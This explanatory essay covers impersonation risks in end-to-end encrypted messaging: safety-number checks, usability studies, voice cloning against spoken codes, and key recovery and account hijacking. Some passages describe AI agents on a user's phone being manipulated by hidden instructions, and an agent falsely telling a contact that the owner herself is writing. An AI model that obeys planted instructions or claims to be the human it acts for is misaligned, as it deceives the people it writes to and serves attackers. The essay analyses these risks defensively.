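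A rental site that followed their advice would look for patterns across all its listings. An attacker running many fake landlords might list nearly identical flats from different accounts that deal mainly with one another, and transactions might repeatedly stop after the tenant pays a deposit. The site could delay showing such a listing, or hold the deposit itself, without deciding whether the landlord is real. AI agents can also imitate normal behaviour, but Zafar and colleagues argue that copying one person's habits is much easier than making thousands of fake accounts collectively behave like a real population.

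They concede that this won't catch the Infinite Impostor, because the conversation it relays is real. For such cases they would limit the damage any one exchange can do. A platform could hold money in escrow until the tenant has the keys to the flat, cap the size of a payment, or delay large transfers. It could also grant new accounts privileges gradually, though that does little against an impostor who exploits an existing relationship.

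Caps protect victims better than they deter attackers. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, each success brings in at most the cap *c*, and each attempt costs *k*, the most an attacker can make per attempt, on average, is:

*p* × *c* − *k*

If the cap is HK$5,000, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs HK$1, the attacker can average HK$4 in profit per attempt, or HK$4 million from a million attempts. The cap protects each victim from ruin, but the fraud still pays because attempts are as cheap as Zafar and colleagues expect. Escrow and waiting periods could do more to discourage it because they reduce the share of attempts that succeed.

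A waiting period might have saved the son in Hong Kong most of his money, but only if he had used it to ring or visit his father. He had little reason to do so because he believed his father had just spoken to him. He would have had a reason if the bank had held the transfer until he confirmed it some other way.

The proposal also works poorly with encrypted messaging. Signal can't judge whether a request for money is suspicious, because its servers can't read the request. The bank or marketplace has to judge the payment instead, or software on Bob's phone has to read his messages.

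Zafar and colleagues acknowledge several other drawbacks. Honest users would face the same delays as fraudsters. A platform would have to learn what normal activity looks like from data that may already include fake accounts, and it couldn't easily count the frauds it had prevented. Platforms would also regulate everyone's transactions, with no settled way to hold them to account.

### Credentials for people who have never met

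Strangers have no shared history with the recipient, so some researchers want to give them other evidence to offer. Microsoft's *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era* proposes that senders attach a cryptographic tag tying each message to an account in a reputation system. The recipient's app checks the tag and displays the sender's reputation. Recipients can use the tag to report a scam, which lowers that reputation. They don't have to register, and the tags are meant to work for email, texts, social media and phone calls.

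In one of Microsoft's examples, someone claiming to be a distant relative texts a tag, then calls about a family reunion. The tag is valid, but the caller's reputation is only medium and the questions are intrusive, so the recipient hangs up and reports the caller. In another, an email from a bank has a high reputation, but the recipient still checks that the link leads to the bank's website.

Checking the link is wise, because a tag shows only that somebody with a reputation to lose has taken responsibility for the message. That reputation falls after people complain, so the system protects later targets better than the first. A scammer who expects one large payment may be willing to lose the reputation. Anyone who hijacks a well-regarded account could also exploit its reputation.

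The system has to connect each account to a real person or organisation, since otherwise a scammer with a ruined reputation could open another account. Microsoft suggests that public records could identify organisations. For individuals, it points to existing schemes such as LinkedIn's partnership with CLEAR, a company that checks government ID. Microsoft does not say who would run the reputation system.

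The tags would also weaken deniability, a protection that encrypted apps often provide. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to mean that nobody, not even the recipient, can prove that a particular user wrote a message. A reputation system needs some assurance that the accused sender sent the message in a complaint. Microsoft says its early research suggests that cryptography can stop the system from learning anything unnecessary, but some assurance about who sent the message seems necessary.

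In 2024, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a different kind of evidence, a "personhood credential" that would let someone show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. It relies on a network of organisations that issue the credentials and on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. World Network, formerly Worldcoin, already scans people's irises in several countries and issues credentials to certify that each holder is a unique human.

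Zafar and colleagues take the 2024 proposal seriously but raise three objections to the whole approach. The first is that guaranteeing one credential per person requires either a central register or several registers that share enough data to find duplicates. This is less of a problem if a website can tolerate a few duplicates. If ten issuers each gave a person one credential and shared no data, a scammer could get at most ten, and that limit would still make it very hard to open 10,000 accounts.

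The second objection is that some people can't provide a usable scan or refuse to on religious grounds, and they would lose more as more services demanded one. The third, and the hardest to answer, is that a system that can recognise every person once could later help a government or company to track them, whatever its founders intended. According to Zafar and colleagues, authorities and courts in several countries have responded to the collection of such data with bans, deletion orders and investigations.

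Personhood credentials would do little to stop someone from impersonating a person Bob knows. Mallory is human, so she can get one honestly, and it wouldn't show that she isn't Alice. The credential would limit how many accounts she could run, unless she paid other people for theirs. She could also let an AI agent use her own.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom users must trust | Privacy cost |
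|---|---|---|---|
| Known device key | The message comes from a device that holds the contact's private key | The contact, and the makers of the phone and app | Little beyond what the app already collects |
| Reputation tag | An account with a certain reputation stands behind the message | Whoever runs the system and whoever checks identities | A link to a real identity, and less deniability |
| Personhood credential | The holder has passed a check that they are human | The issuers | Often a body scan, and a system that others could repurpose |
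| Judging the action | The request looks normal or stays within a limit | The platform or bank | The platform or bank must see the activity |

### Messages from the right device

Keys help least when someone misuses the device. In the simplest case, anyone who has Alice's unlocked phone for a minute can write to Bob, and the app will encrypt the message with her keys as usual. A fingerprint lock on the app would stop a stranger, but perhaps not a partner who knows her passcode. Malware can also send messages from her phone, remotely and for much longer. It can read messages after the app has decrypted them and learn how Alice writes.

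AI assistants need much of the same access, and owners often grant it willingly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described how this worked before Apple released iOS 27 for the iPhone. An Android user could ask Google's Gemini to send a friend a WhatsApp message, written as a haiku, saying a meeting was off. Another Google feature, if given access to notifications, could read and answer messages from both WhatsApp and Signal. Siri could read messages aloud and reply to them. Gemini can now also operate other companies' apps to order food and book rides, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning*.

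An agent that arranges Alice's social life may need her calendar, browser, payment methods and private messages, as Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, points out in CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*. An attacker who takes over the agent could get access to all of them at once.

On 20 November 2026 Signal announced that it was restricting the assistants built into phones. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, explains that these assistants capture the screen to answer questions and carry out tasks. Signal now prevents screenshots of the app on iOS 27, and does the same on Android when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Pogorelec (2026), in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, tried taking a screenshot and got only Signal's logo on a white background. Signal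 had used the same method on Windows in May 2025 to block Microsoft's Recall, which photographs the screen every few seconds, as jlund (2025) describes in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*.

Whittaker acknowledges several gaps. Users can turn the protection off, which may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own. An assistant might still find messages in files on the device. Signal can't offer the block on Macs because Apple doesn't provide suitable tools, although Pogorelec notes that Mac users can exclude Signal in Siri's settings. Whittaker also wants better defences against agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse. Many of these agents use accessibility settings, which are meant to help people operate their apps but can give an agent very broad access.

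EFF's Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, calls the change "a useful new barrier" and is pleased that it is on by default. A month earlier, in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, Klosowski (2026) had praised Apple for adding the option to exclude apps in iOS 27.2. More broadly, EFF demands that AI built into a device never reach encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

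Signal presents the block as a privacy measure, and it helps only indirectly against impersonation. An assistant that can't see a chat can't copy Alice's style from it or obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a message there. But blocking screenshots doesn't by itself stop an agent from sending messages. Bob also can't control the settings on Alice's phone. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* similarly advises readers to ask whether the person they are talking to will respect their privacy. Even before AI, Alice could have shown Bob's messages to somebody else.

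### When Alice's own agent writes to Bob

Whether a message from Alice's agent counts as impersonation depends on whether she authorised it and whether Bob has good reason to think she wrote it herself. Because the key is the same in every case, checking it doesn't show whether the message is impersonation.

If Alice asks Gemini to send a haiku cancelling a meeting, she has chosen the message and the recipient, as if she had dictated a letter. If her agent checks her calendar and accepts Bob's invitation to dinner, he may wrongly think she typed the reply, but the acceptance is still hers. However, if Bob asks "Is that really you?" before sending money and the agent says yes, it is impersonating her, even if she told it to deal with all her messages, because Bob was asking whether she was there. If an attacker has manipulated the agent, as in the experiments in *Your Agent, Their Asset*,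 the attacker is impersonating Alice through her own phone.

Fraud depends mostly on whether Alice authorised the message. Bob isn't defrauded if her agent accurately passes on her request for a loan. In a friendship, who wrote the message also matters. If Bob's mother died and he later learned that an agent had written Alice's condolences, he might feel deceived even though she had approved every word.

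Disclosure would resolve many of these cases. In March, the campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) began campaigning for stronger privacy protections in AI agents. Its *AI SNITCHES* demands that every agent declare itself in a chat and be as noticeable as a human participant, and that any participant be able to ban agents from a private conversation. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted apps generally stay off until users opt in, and list getting consent from a whole group among the difficulties.

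Device keys could help enforce such a rule. An app could give Alice's agent its own key, as WhatsApp does for each linked device, and label its messages "sent by Alice's assistant". Bob could then let the assistant accept invitations but ignore its requests for money. An agent that worked by tapping Alice's screen might escape the label, because its input would look like Alice typing, and attackers would have no reason to make their malware identify itself.

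### What a known key is still good for

Defenders of device keys can accept most of this criticism and reply that keys have a narrower purpose. A known key shows that today's message comes from the same account or device as earlier ones.

Continuity rules out nearly everyone who might want to impersonate Alice. If a request for money arrives from an unknown number in her voice, the sender could be anyone with a recording of her. If it arrives in the conversation Bob has had with her since 2019, under the same key, it came from Alice, from someone who has got into her account or phone, or from software running there.

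The reasoning in *The End of Trust* also supports this reply more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Zafar and colleagues argue that detectors, staff training and identity checks are failing because they all depend on telling synthetic material from the real thing. Comparing two keys doesn't require that distinction, and a model that can copy Alice's voice perfectly is no closer to having her private key. The paper counts credentials among the things attackers can now produce at negligible cost. That worry is reasonable for a scanned passport, but not for a private key that has never left a phone.

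Bob can also combine keys with the alternatives. A known key is useful because Alice and Bob already share plenty of context, and Microsoft designed its tags for people who share little or none. A bank's waiting period can help when a thief has hijacked Alice's account, which is when the key is least useful.

But continuity can break when Alice replaces her phone or changes her number, and Bob then has to decide whether an unfamiliar key is hers. Continuity also protects him only if he distrusts messages and calls that arrive through any other channel.

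## Do people check keys, and do they notice a false one?

Comparing safety numbers exposes a substituted key if people compare them correctly and act on the result. Researchers have tested whether people do this since 2016, mostly in laboratories, and participants have struggled at every stage. Some never compare keys, some compare them wrongly, and some dismiss a warning that a contact's key has changed. These failures need different remedies, because a shorter code doesn't help people who never look at it, and a reminder to look does little for people who then check the wrong thing.

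### Most people never check

Fifteen of the 18 people in the main round of Häring and colleagues' whistleblower experiment had never checked a contact's safety number in any app. This seems typical. *Sounds Good?* (2024), a paper on exchanging contacts in groups, cites half a dozen earlier studies for its conclusion that people almost never check. Checking takes more work in groups because the apps compare keys for only two people at a time. Ten colleagues who all want to check one another need 45 comparisons (10 × 9 ÷ 2).

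Many people don't know there is anything to check. In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of friends to send a credit card number over WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. The friends had to make sure they were talking to each other and that nobody else could read the messages. Twelve pairs received only a general warning about threats. Their success rate across the three apps was 14%, and ten of the twelve pairs never completed a key comparison. Instead, they made video calls or asked questions that only the friend could answer.

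Another 24 pairs first read slides explaining that secure apps use a key and that both people must see the same one. Their success rate was 79% overall, ranging from 63% for Facebook Messenger to 96% for Viber, which at the time guided users through the comparison during a call. Finding and completing the check took about 11 minutes on average. The paper also reported that people located the check faster in some apps than in others, but USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2017) withdrew that claim as a statistical error. Nobody attacked these conversations, so the experiment measured whether people could carry out the check, not whether they would catch an impostor.

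Better screens can replace some of the teaching. Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues redesigned Signal to lead users to the check (*Action Needed!*, 2018), and 90% of participants then found and completed it, according to Yadav, Gosain and colleagues (*Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging*, 2022). But people at home have no researcher asking them to secure a conversation. Skipping the check may also be reasonable for ordinary users, even those who understand it, because the attack is rare and the check takes effort, as Wu and colleagues argue in work cited by Fischer, Keil and colleagues (*If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore*, 2025).

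### Comparing keys and getting it wrong

In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues gave 28 computer science students in Vienna phones with Signal installed, let them chat with a researcher playing a contact called Bob, and then attacked the conversations by substituting Bob's key. Signal stopped delivering messages and showed an error, so everyone noticed something was wrong. The instructions told the students to verify Bob and said they could ask him into the room.

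Twenty students reached the screen that displayed the keys, and seven compared them correctly. Three of those seven suspected some kind of attack, while three others thought the app was broken. Another 13 students believed they had verified Bob when they hadn't. Six of them thought they had verified him by accepting the new key. Four had met Bob or asked him questions, which could tell them who Bob was but not whose key the phone was using.

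Signal's screens have changed a great deal since 2016, when the Android app displayed each person's key as a string of letters and digits, with no instructions, and didn't record whom the user had verified. The app now shows a single safety number with a QR code, lets users mark a contact as verified, and since August 2026 can check a key automatically. The success rate of 7 in 28 was therefore measured on a version of the app that no longer exists, although the confusion between a person and a key continued after that version was replaced.

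It reappeared in Häring and colleagues' experiment, which used a recent version of Signal with a red banner pointing to the checks. Participants could earn a €9 bonus but would lose all of it for one wrong decision. Even so, seven of the 18 sent the secret documents to an impostor. Four of the seven had noticed that a code didn't match and asked the supposed journalist to explain or prove who they were. The impostor replied with the safety number of the chat they were in, which matched the number on the participant's screen because both phones had calculated it from the impostor's key. One impostor explained the earlier mismatch by saying he had reinstalled Signal.

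All the journalists were impostors, which one participant compared to an exam where every question has the same answer. The researchers therefore treat their failure rate as an upper limit. They suggest that the app could detect a safety number pasted into a chat and warn the user, which would be an easy way to prevent the most common mistake they saw.

Comparing codes is harder when the two people are apart, even if they do it carefully. In *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (Shirvanian, Saxena and George, 2017), 25 students compared codes with an examiner who sat either next to them or in another room. For each method, the students judged three false codes and two true ones.

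| How they compared the codes | False codes accepted, same room | False codes accepted, separate rooms | True codes rejected, separate rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a QR code | 1.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Looking at two images | 2.7% | 13% | 19% |
| Looking at two numbers | 2.7% | 40% | 23% |
| Hearing a number over a call | Not tested | 26% | 0% |

Two people in the same room can compare codes by holding their phones side by side. When they are apart, the other person's code arrives in a text message on the same phone, so the user has to memorise part of it and switch apps to compare.

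The 40% figure overstates the danger from an ordinary attack, because the researchers made most of the false codes very similar to the true ones. About 60% of answers were wrong when the two codes differed by one digit, and about half were wrong when they differed by one block of digits. Those figures imply that people accepted only around one in ten of the completely different codes, which are the kind a false key normally produces.

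The same caution applies to *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023), a University of York study of 162 people recruited online. Participants compared pairs of codes that were 20, 40 or 60 digits long. Signal and WhatsApp use 60. In the difficult pairs, only one block of five digits differed, just past the middle, where people pay least attention. Participants accepted 13% of these pairs as matching at 20 digits, 31% at 40 and 44% at 60. Nearly a third of those with the longest codes missed all four false pairs they saw. The paper concludes that Signal's and WhatsApp's codes are considerably less secure than people usually assume.

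That conclusion is too gloomy, because Mallory can't easily produce such a near miss. She would have to generate keys until one had a fingerprint that matched 25 particular digits. Each attempt has a 1 in 10²⁵ chance, and the apps deliberately run the hash function 5,200 times per fingerprint to slow her down:

10²⁵ × 5,200 = 5.2 × 10²⁸ hashes

A million computers, each calculating a billion hashes a second, would need about 1.6 million years to forge a longer code. Shorter codes are easier to compare but much easier to forge. In a 20-digit code, each person's half has ten digits, and one such computer could match all ten in about 14 hours.

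People also did much better on pairs that were completely different. Only 22 of the 184 people who finished the York study got any of these wrong, and the researchers excluded them as inattentive. Codes that nearly match are a practical danger if the attacker can alter the code in transit, for example by changing a few digits in a text message.

### Why people dismiss key-change warnings

An app that warns Bob whenever a contact's key changes will nearly always be reporting a new phone or a reinstalled app. Some invented but plausible numbers show how lopsided this is. Suppose that Bob has 120 contacts, that each of them changes keys for a harmless reason once every three years, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of somebody substituting a false key for theirs. Then in a year Bob can expect:

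harmless warnings: 120 ÷ 3 = 40

warnings caused by a false key: 120 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0012

chance that a given warning is real: 0.0012 ÷ 40.0012 ≈ 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000

Bob would see a real attack about once every 830 years. If he investigated every warning and each took the 11 minutes that people needed in the 2017 experiment, he would spend about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work, for each false key he caught. Long before then he will have learned that the warning means a friend has bought a phone, and he will dismiss it without reading it.

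Yadav and colleagues expect the same result, warning that repeated confirmations could tire people and teach them to ignore the messages. Some people ignore the messages even without that repetition. In the Vienna experiment, four of the 28 students accepted Bob's new key without reading the text, although only one already used Signal.

WhatsApp leaves key-change notifications off by default to avoid annoying users. Fischer and colleagues point out that someone who has carefully verified a contact may therefore never learn that the key has since changed, and so go on feeling secure.

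A key-change warning is more likely to be real for people whom someone has a reason to attack. If a journalist's source has a 1 in 100 chance per year of a substituted key and changes phones every three years, about one warning in 34 comes from a substituted key, so it makes sense for the journalist to investigate every warning.

It also changes for fraud. A thief who registers Alice's account on another phone causes the same warning as a new phone would, and this probably happens much more often than an attack on the directory. Suppose that the chance is 1 in 1,000 per year. Only one warning in about 330 then involves a thief, so Bob still has little reason to act on the warning alone. But suppose Alice's account asks him for money soon afterwards. If half of thieves do this, and only one in 1,000 friends who have really changed phones does, then for each contact in a year:

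thief who asks for money: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

friend who asks for money: 0.333 × 0.001 = 0.00033

chance that it is a thief: 0.0005 ÷ 0.00083 ≈ 60%

A key change that means almost nothing on Monday can therefore be strong evidence on Tuesday, when the request arrives. Apps usually show the notice once, at the moment of the change, and leave Bob to remember it. Repeating it next to a request for money would be more useful, although the app on Bob's phone would have to recognise the request. (A thief who links a device instead may cause no warning at all.)

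### When the voice reading the code may be a copy

People who can't meet can read a code to each other over a call. ZRTP, a protocol for encrypting voice calls, was designed to make this quick. The two phones agree on a key by Diffie–Hellman, and each displays a short authentication string, which is a few characters or words calculated from the key. *Short Authentication String usability study* (Arcieri, 2015), a message to a mailing list on secure messaging, describes the basic idea as callers comparing these strings over a channel that may itself be insecure. Telegram displays emojis during calls for a similar purpose.

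Two words, each from a list of 256, allow only 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations. A computer could search through keys until it found one that gave the right words, so ZRTP forces one side to commit itself first:

1. Alice's phone sends a hash of her public number, but not the number.
2. Bob's phone sends his public number.
3. Alice's phone reveals her number, and Bob's phone checks it against the hash.

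If Mallory is in the middle, she has to choose her own numbers before she has seen the ones she needs to match. Her chance of making both phones show the same words is 1 in 65,536. (Words have drawbacks of their own, as Backchannel's testers found when they misheard them.)

The rest of the protection comes from the speakers' voices. Mallory is already relaying the call, so she could replace the words Alice says with the ones Bob expects. When designing ZRTP, its developers could reasonably assume that she couldn't do this convincingly in Alice's voice.

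Shirvanian and colleagues describe how an attacker, Mallory, could use recordings to fake part of a spoken code. Suppose Alice's phone shows 1234 and Bob's shows 4567. Mallory has recordings of Bob saying "one", "three" and "four", but not "two". As Bob reads out his code, she replaces three of the digits, and Alice hears 1534, which has only one wrong digit. Mallory can fake only the digits she has recorded, but with a cloned voice she could fake any digit or word, so Alice would hear exactly the code on her screen.

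In the same researchers' listening test, students who heard codes over a call accepted all the true ones and 26% of the false ones. They accepted more of the false codes when the difference was small. If a voice clone reads out the expected code, there is no difference to notice, so a listener who believes the voice will almost certainly accept the code. The test can't show how many listeners would believe a cloned voice, because the examiner spoke in their own voice.

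Many people would probably be fooled by a fake voice reading out a key's digits. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* estimates that people's ability to detect fakes is close to guessing. That estimate covers more than voices, and people may do better with a close friend than with a stranger. But hearing digits read out gives the listener less to go on than a chat, since there are no jokes, memories or turns of phrase to recognise.

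A video call is no longer much help in confirming who someone is. The untrained pairs in Vaziripour and colleagues' 2017 experiment tried to identify each other by voice, face and shared knowledge, and the researchers suggested building future checks around that habit. AI can now copy the voice and face, and a hijacked chat history can supply much of the shared knowledge.

Mallory still has to control the call. With ZRTP, or any app whose users compare codes over its own calls, an attacker in the middle of the connection already does. If Alice and Bob check their Signal keys over an ordinary phone call, she has to intercept that call too, at the right moment, and imitate both voices. ZRTP also saves a secret from each call and mixes it into the next one, so two people who compared words years ago, before voice cloning was easy, can still benefit from that check.

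A scammer with a lookalike account doesn't need a false key. If she calls Bob, imitating Alice's voice, and reads out the safety number for the new chat, it will match.

### What each remedy asks of people

| Remedy | What the user has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a QR code in person | Meet each contact, and meet again after a key change | Few people do it, and many contacts live far away |
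| Blocking messages after a key change | Approve the new key before writing | Nearly all the interruptions are harmless |
| Automatic check with a button | Tap the button for each contact | Most people don't know when or why to use it |
| Fully automatic check | Nothing, unless there is an alarm | The alarm has to be rare and clear |

Scanning is the most reliable of these, and it doesn't depend on anyone's voice. In Shirvanian and colleagues' experiment, the only error with QR codes came from a student who reported a match when the app showed a mismatch. Some developers have tried to make scanning compulsory. Zendo, a messaging app, didn't let two people chat until they had scanned each other's codes or touched their phones together. Vaziripour and colleagues planned to test it in 2017 but dropped it after severe technical problems in the pilot.

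Blocking messages gets people's attention but doesn't show them what to do next. Signal's 2016 error stopped the conversation and all 28 students noticed it, yet only a quarter compared the keys properly. Developers dislike interruptions too. *Evaluation of ZRTP clients* (Schürmann) reported that when a security check failed, every app tested except Signal continued the call over an insecure connection instead of ending it. (Signal has since stopped using ZRTP.) According to Fischer and colleagues' summary, *Secure Messaging Authentication Ceremonies Are Broken* (Herzberg, Leibowitz and colleagues, 2021) recommends that messaging companies require only high-risk users to make the check, and stop them from sending messages until they have. This makes sense because a warning is reasonably likely to be real for these users.

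With an automatic check, people don't have to compare keys themselves, but they may still have to press a button to start it. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 WhatsApp users in Germany and had them run its automatic check without any explanation. Some felt a little safer afterwards. Others suspected the animation was only for show, and one found it too fast to be convincing. Some felt less safe, because they thought the button had switched encryption on and their earlier messages had gone out unprotected. They also couldn't tell whether to repeat the check before every message or never again.

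The interviews are too few to show how common each reaction is, but they give good reason not to ask people to operate a system whose purpose they can't see. Fischer and colleagues recommend running the check entirely in the background and showing a warning only when it detects an attack. Asking people to judge a profile is no better, since participants in the SocFakeID experiment accepted 93% of the fakes.

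Yadav and colleagues designed three systems that detect false keys without involving the user:

- **Phones as auditors.** The company keeps a public log of keys, and users' phones compare what the server has told each of them.
- **Anonymous lookups.** Phones request keys without revealing who is asking, so the server can't tell whether it is answering Alice, whom it wants to deceive, or Bob, whose phone would recognise a false key for Bob.
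- **Anonymous auditors.** Phones repeatedly and anonymously ask the server for its current version of the log. A server that maintains two versions can't reliably give each phone the right one, and the phones don't have to contact each other.

When lookups are anonymous, a dishonest server can't tell whether Alice or Bob is requesting Bob's key, so it risks sending Bob the false one. If it gives the false key in half of all lookups, the chance that Bob's phone sees only the true key in ten independent lookups is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The server could give the false key less often, but then Alice's phone would usually receive the true one and could notice that it differs from the key she is using. Detection still takes time, as it does with key transparency.

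Yadav and colleagues built prototypes to show that all three systems were feasible. They used phones as auditors partly because they saw no evidence that outside organisations would do the work. Companies such as Cloudflare now do it (The Next Web, *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*), so anonymous checks by phones would mainly guard against a dishonest auditor.

The strongest argument for full automation is that it would make warnings rarer and more likely to be real. When Alice changes phones, her new phone creates the new key, so it can confirm the key's entry in the log automatically. Suppose that these background checks clear 99.9% of harmless changes and still catch every false key. Bob's 40 warnings a year about harmless changes would fall to 0.04, or one every 25 years, and the chance that a warning is real would rise from 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 34.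 With warnings this rare, an app could reasonably block messages and require a proper check. It would also have to give clear instructions, since some of Fischer and colleagues' participants said they wouldn't know what to do if the check failed.

An automatic check can't detect an impostor whose key is correct for the account they are using. Yadav and colleagues exclude attacks that deceive the user, as well as attacks on the phone itself. The scenario that Fischer and colleagues gave their participants happens to illustrate how a user could be deceived. A good friend called Emma has a new phone and number, and the participant has to add her, run the automatic check and send her credit card details. Many scams begin the same way, and the check would still succeed if the new number belonged to a scammer.

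One participant said they would probably ring Emma first, unless the two of them had already talked about it that day. Calling her is a sensible precaution against a danger the check doesn't cover, provided the call goes to her old number and she answers it herself. Another participant wondered what the check would prove if someone had moved a stolen SIM card to another phone: "In the end I still don't know who is holding the phone."

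## Can a lost device be replaced without helping thieves?

Sometimes Alice really has lost her phone. If it held the only copy of her private key, she needs a new key and has to give her contacts the same explanation for it that an impostor would give. If there is another copy, she can restore her key from it, but so can anyone who steals that copy or tricks her into handing it over. In 2025 and 2026, attackers hijacked thousands of messaging accounts, mainly on Signal, by misusing features for changing phones or adding a second device.

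### Starting again, or restoring the old key

If Alice loses her phone, the simplest solution is to install the app on a new one, which generates a new key. In Signal or WhatsApp, she then enters a code from a text message to prove she controls her phone number, and the server replaces her old key with the new one. This is easy for Alice, but also for a thief who gets the code. Her contacts may see a key-change warning, but most will ignore it. In an app with no directory, such as Backchannel, Alice would have to pair with every contact again.

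A seed phrase lets Alice keep her old key. When she sets up the app, it picks a large random number, calculates her private key from it, and displays the number as a list of words for her to write down. One common format uses twelve words from a list of 2,048, with a built-in check against copying errors, which leaves 2¹²⁸ valid phrases. A computer that tested a trillion phrases a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Nobody will guess the phrase, but Alice could lose it, or somebody could find it or talk her into revealing it.

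If Alice restores her old key from the phrase, her contacts see no warning because the key is the same. They also see no warning if a thief restores it. Alice can't cancel a stolen phrase as she would a bank card, so she has to abandon the key it produces. Signal uses a similar secret for a narrower purpose. The Star's *The clever trick hackers are using to break into Signal accounts* (2026) describes a 64-character recovery key that is the only way to read a user's cloud backup.

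### Twenty guesses at a four-digit code

Many people would lose a list of twelve words but can remember a PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so recovery by PIN works only if something limits the number of guesses.

The social network X does this in its encrypted chat system. The app splits a user's private keys into three shares and sends each to a separate service, called a realm. Any two shares are enough to rebuild the keys, while one alone reveals nothing. On a new phone, the user enters a passcode, and the phone proves to each realm that it knows the passcode without sending it. Each realm deletes its share after the twentieth wrong attempt. If the passcode is a random four-digit number, a thief's chance is:

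20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2%, or 1 in 500

(A determined thief could do slightly better. If each guess uses up an attempt at only two of the three realms, she can rotate between pairs and stretch 60 attempts into 30 guesses, for a chance of 0.3%.)

Those are good odds for one user, but less good for a whole network. An attacker who could make 20 guesses at each of a million accounts would get into about 2,000 of them and destroy the backups of the other 998,000. People also don't choose codes at random. If 5% of users picked one of the 20 most popular codes, the attacker would get into at least 50,000 accounts. A random six-digit code would reduce the chance per account to 1 in 50,000.

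X runs all three realms and acknowledges that keeping them separate would give little protection by itself, so two of them run on tamper-resistant hardware. This hardware is meant to enforce the limit even against X's own administrators. Since recovery takes two shares, at least one must come from that hardware. Users could depend less on X if independent organisations held the shares, because two of those organisations would have to conspire. Neither arrangement protects Alice if she types her passcode into a chat with a scammer.

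Signal's PIN protects the user's profile and contact list. If the user turns on a setting called registration lock, which Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends, nobody can register the account on another phone without both the phone number and the PIN. The PIN doesn't restore the old identity key, so contacts still see a changed safety number when someone registers again.

### Three friends out of five

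Alice could also trust her friends instead of a company. The usual method is secret sharing, invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Suppose her secret is the number 7, and she wants any three of five friends to be able to restore it. Her phone picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to define a curve:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*²

Each friend gets one point on the curve. The first gets *f*(1) = 12, the second *f*(2) = 23 and the third *f*(3) = 40, and so on. Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so three friends can calculate where it started:

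*f*(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

Two friends learn nothing, because for every possible secret there is a curve that passes through their two points. (Real systems use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime.)

The number of friends required is a compromise between losing the key and having it stolen. Suppose that each friend has a 20% chance of being unable to help, perhaps because they have lost their share too, and a 5% chance of being willing to join a plot against Alice. With a three-of-five split, Alice loses her key if at least three friends can't help, and a plot succeeds if at least three join it:

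loss: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

collusion: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

A scammer could ring all five friends in Alice's voice and say that she has lost her phone, which may be a bigger danger than collusion. The last column of the table assumes that each friend has a 30% chance of believing the caller.

| Friends needed | Alice can't recover her key | Friends conspire | A scammer deceives enough friends |
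|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 47% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.12% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.003% | 3.1% |

These calculations optimistically assume that each friend decides independently. Friends talk to each other, so one who believes the scammer may persuade the rest, although one who has just seen the real Alice could also expose the fraud. Friends can protect Alice by releasing their shares only in person, but she might then wait weeks to get her key back if three of them live far away.

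### A second device, and how to shut out the first

If Alice has already linked a laptop to her account, losing the phone costs her very little. The laptop still has her keys and contacts, and the people she writes to notice nothing. If someone has stolen the phone, however, she also needs to shut it out. Ink & Switch explains that a central server would normally do this by withdrawing the device's access. Backchannel has no such server, so the laptop has to ask the phone to erase itself:

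1. The laptop sends the phone a message called a tombstone.
2. The phone confirms that it has received the tombstone, then deletes its keys, contacts and messages without showing anything on the screen.
3. The laptop removes the phone from its records.

A thief can block the tombstone by keeping the phone offline. Ink & Switch suggests adding a server that would deliver it as soon as anyone opened the app, even if the laptop was off. That helps against a careless thief, but one who copies the phone's data before reconnecting it will still have the keys, and Alice's contacts' phones will continue to accept them. Either device can also erase the other, so a thief with the unlocked phone might erase Alice's laptop first.

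| Way back | What the owner needs | How a thief could use it | Do contacts see a new key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key | Control of the phone number or account | Obtain the text-message code | Yes |
| Seed phrase | The words | Find them or ask for them | No |
| Passcode checked by servers | A short code | Ask for it, or guess a common one | No, if it restores the old private key |
| Shares held by friends | Enough friends | Deceive enough of them | No |
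| Linked device | Another working device | Trick the owner into linking one | Usually not |

### The Signal and WhatsApp hijackings

In February 2025 Google warned about hackers sending fake invitations to Signal groups. People who accepted unknowingly linked the hackers' device to their own account. The first targets were Ukrainian soldiers, but Google expected the attacks to spread to civilians, according to InternetUA's *Пов’язані з ФСБ хакери атакують акаунти європейських журналістів і політиків* (2026).

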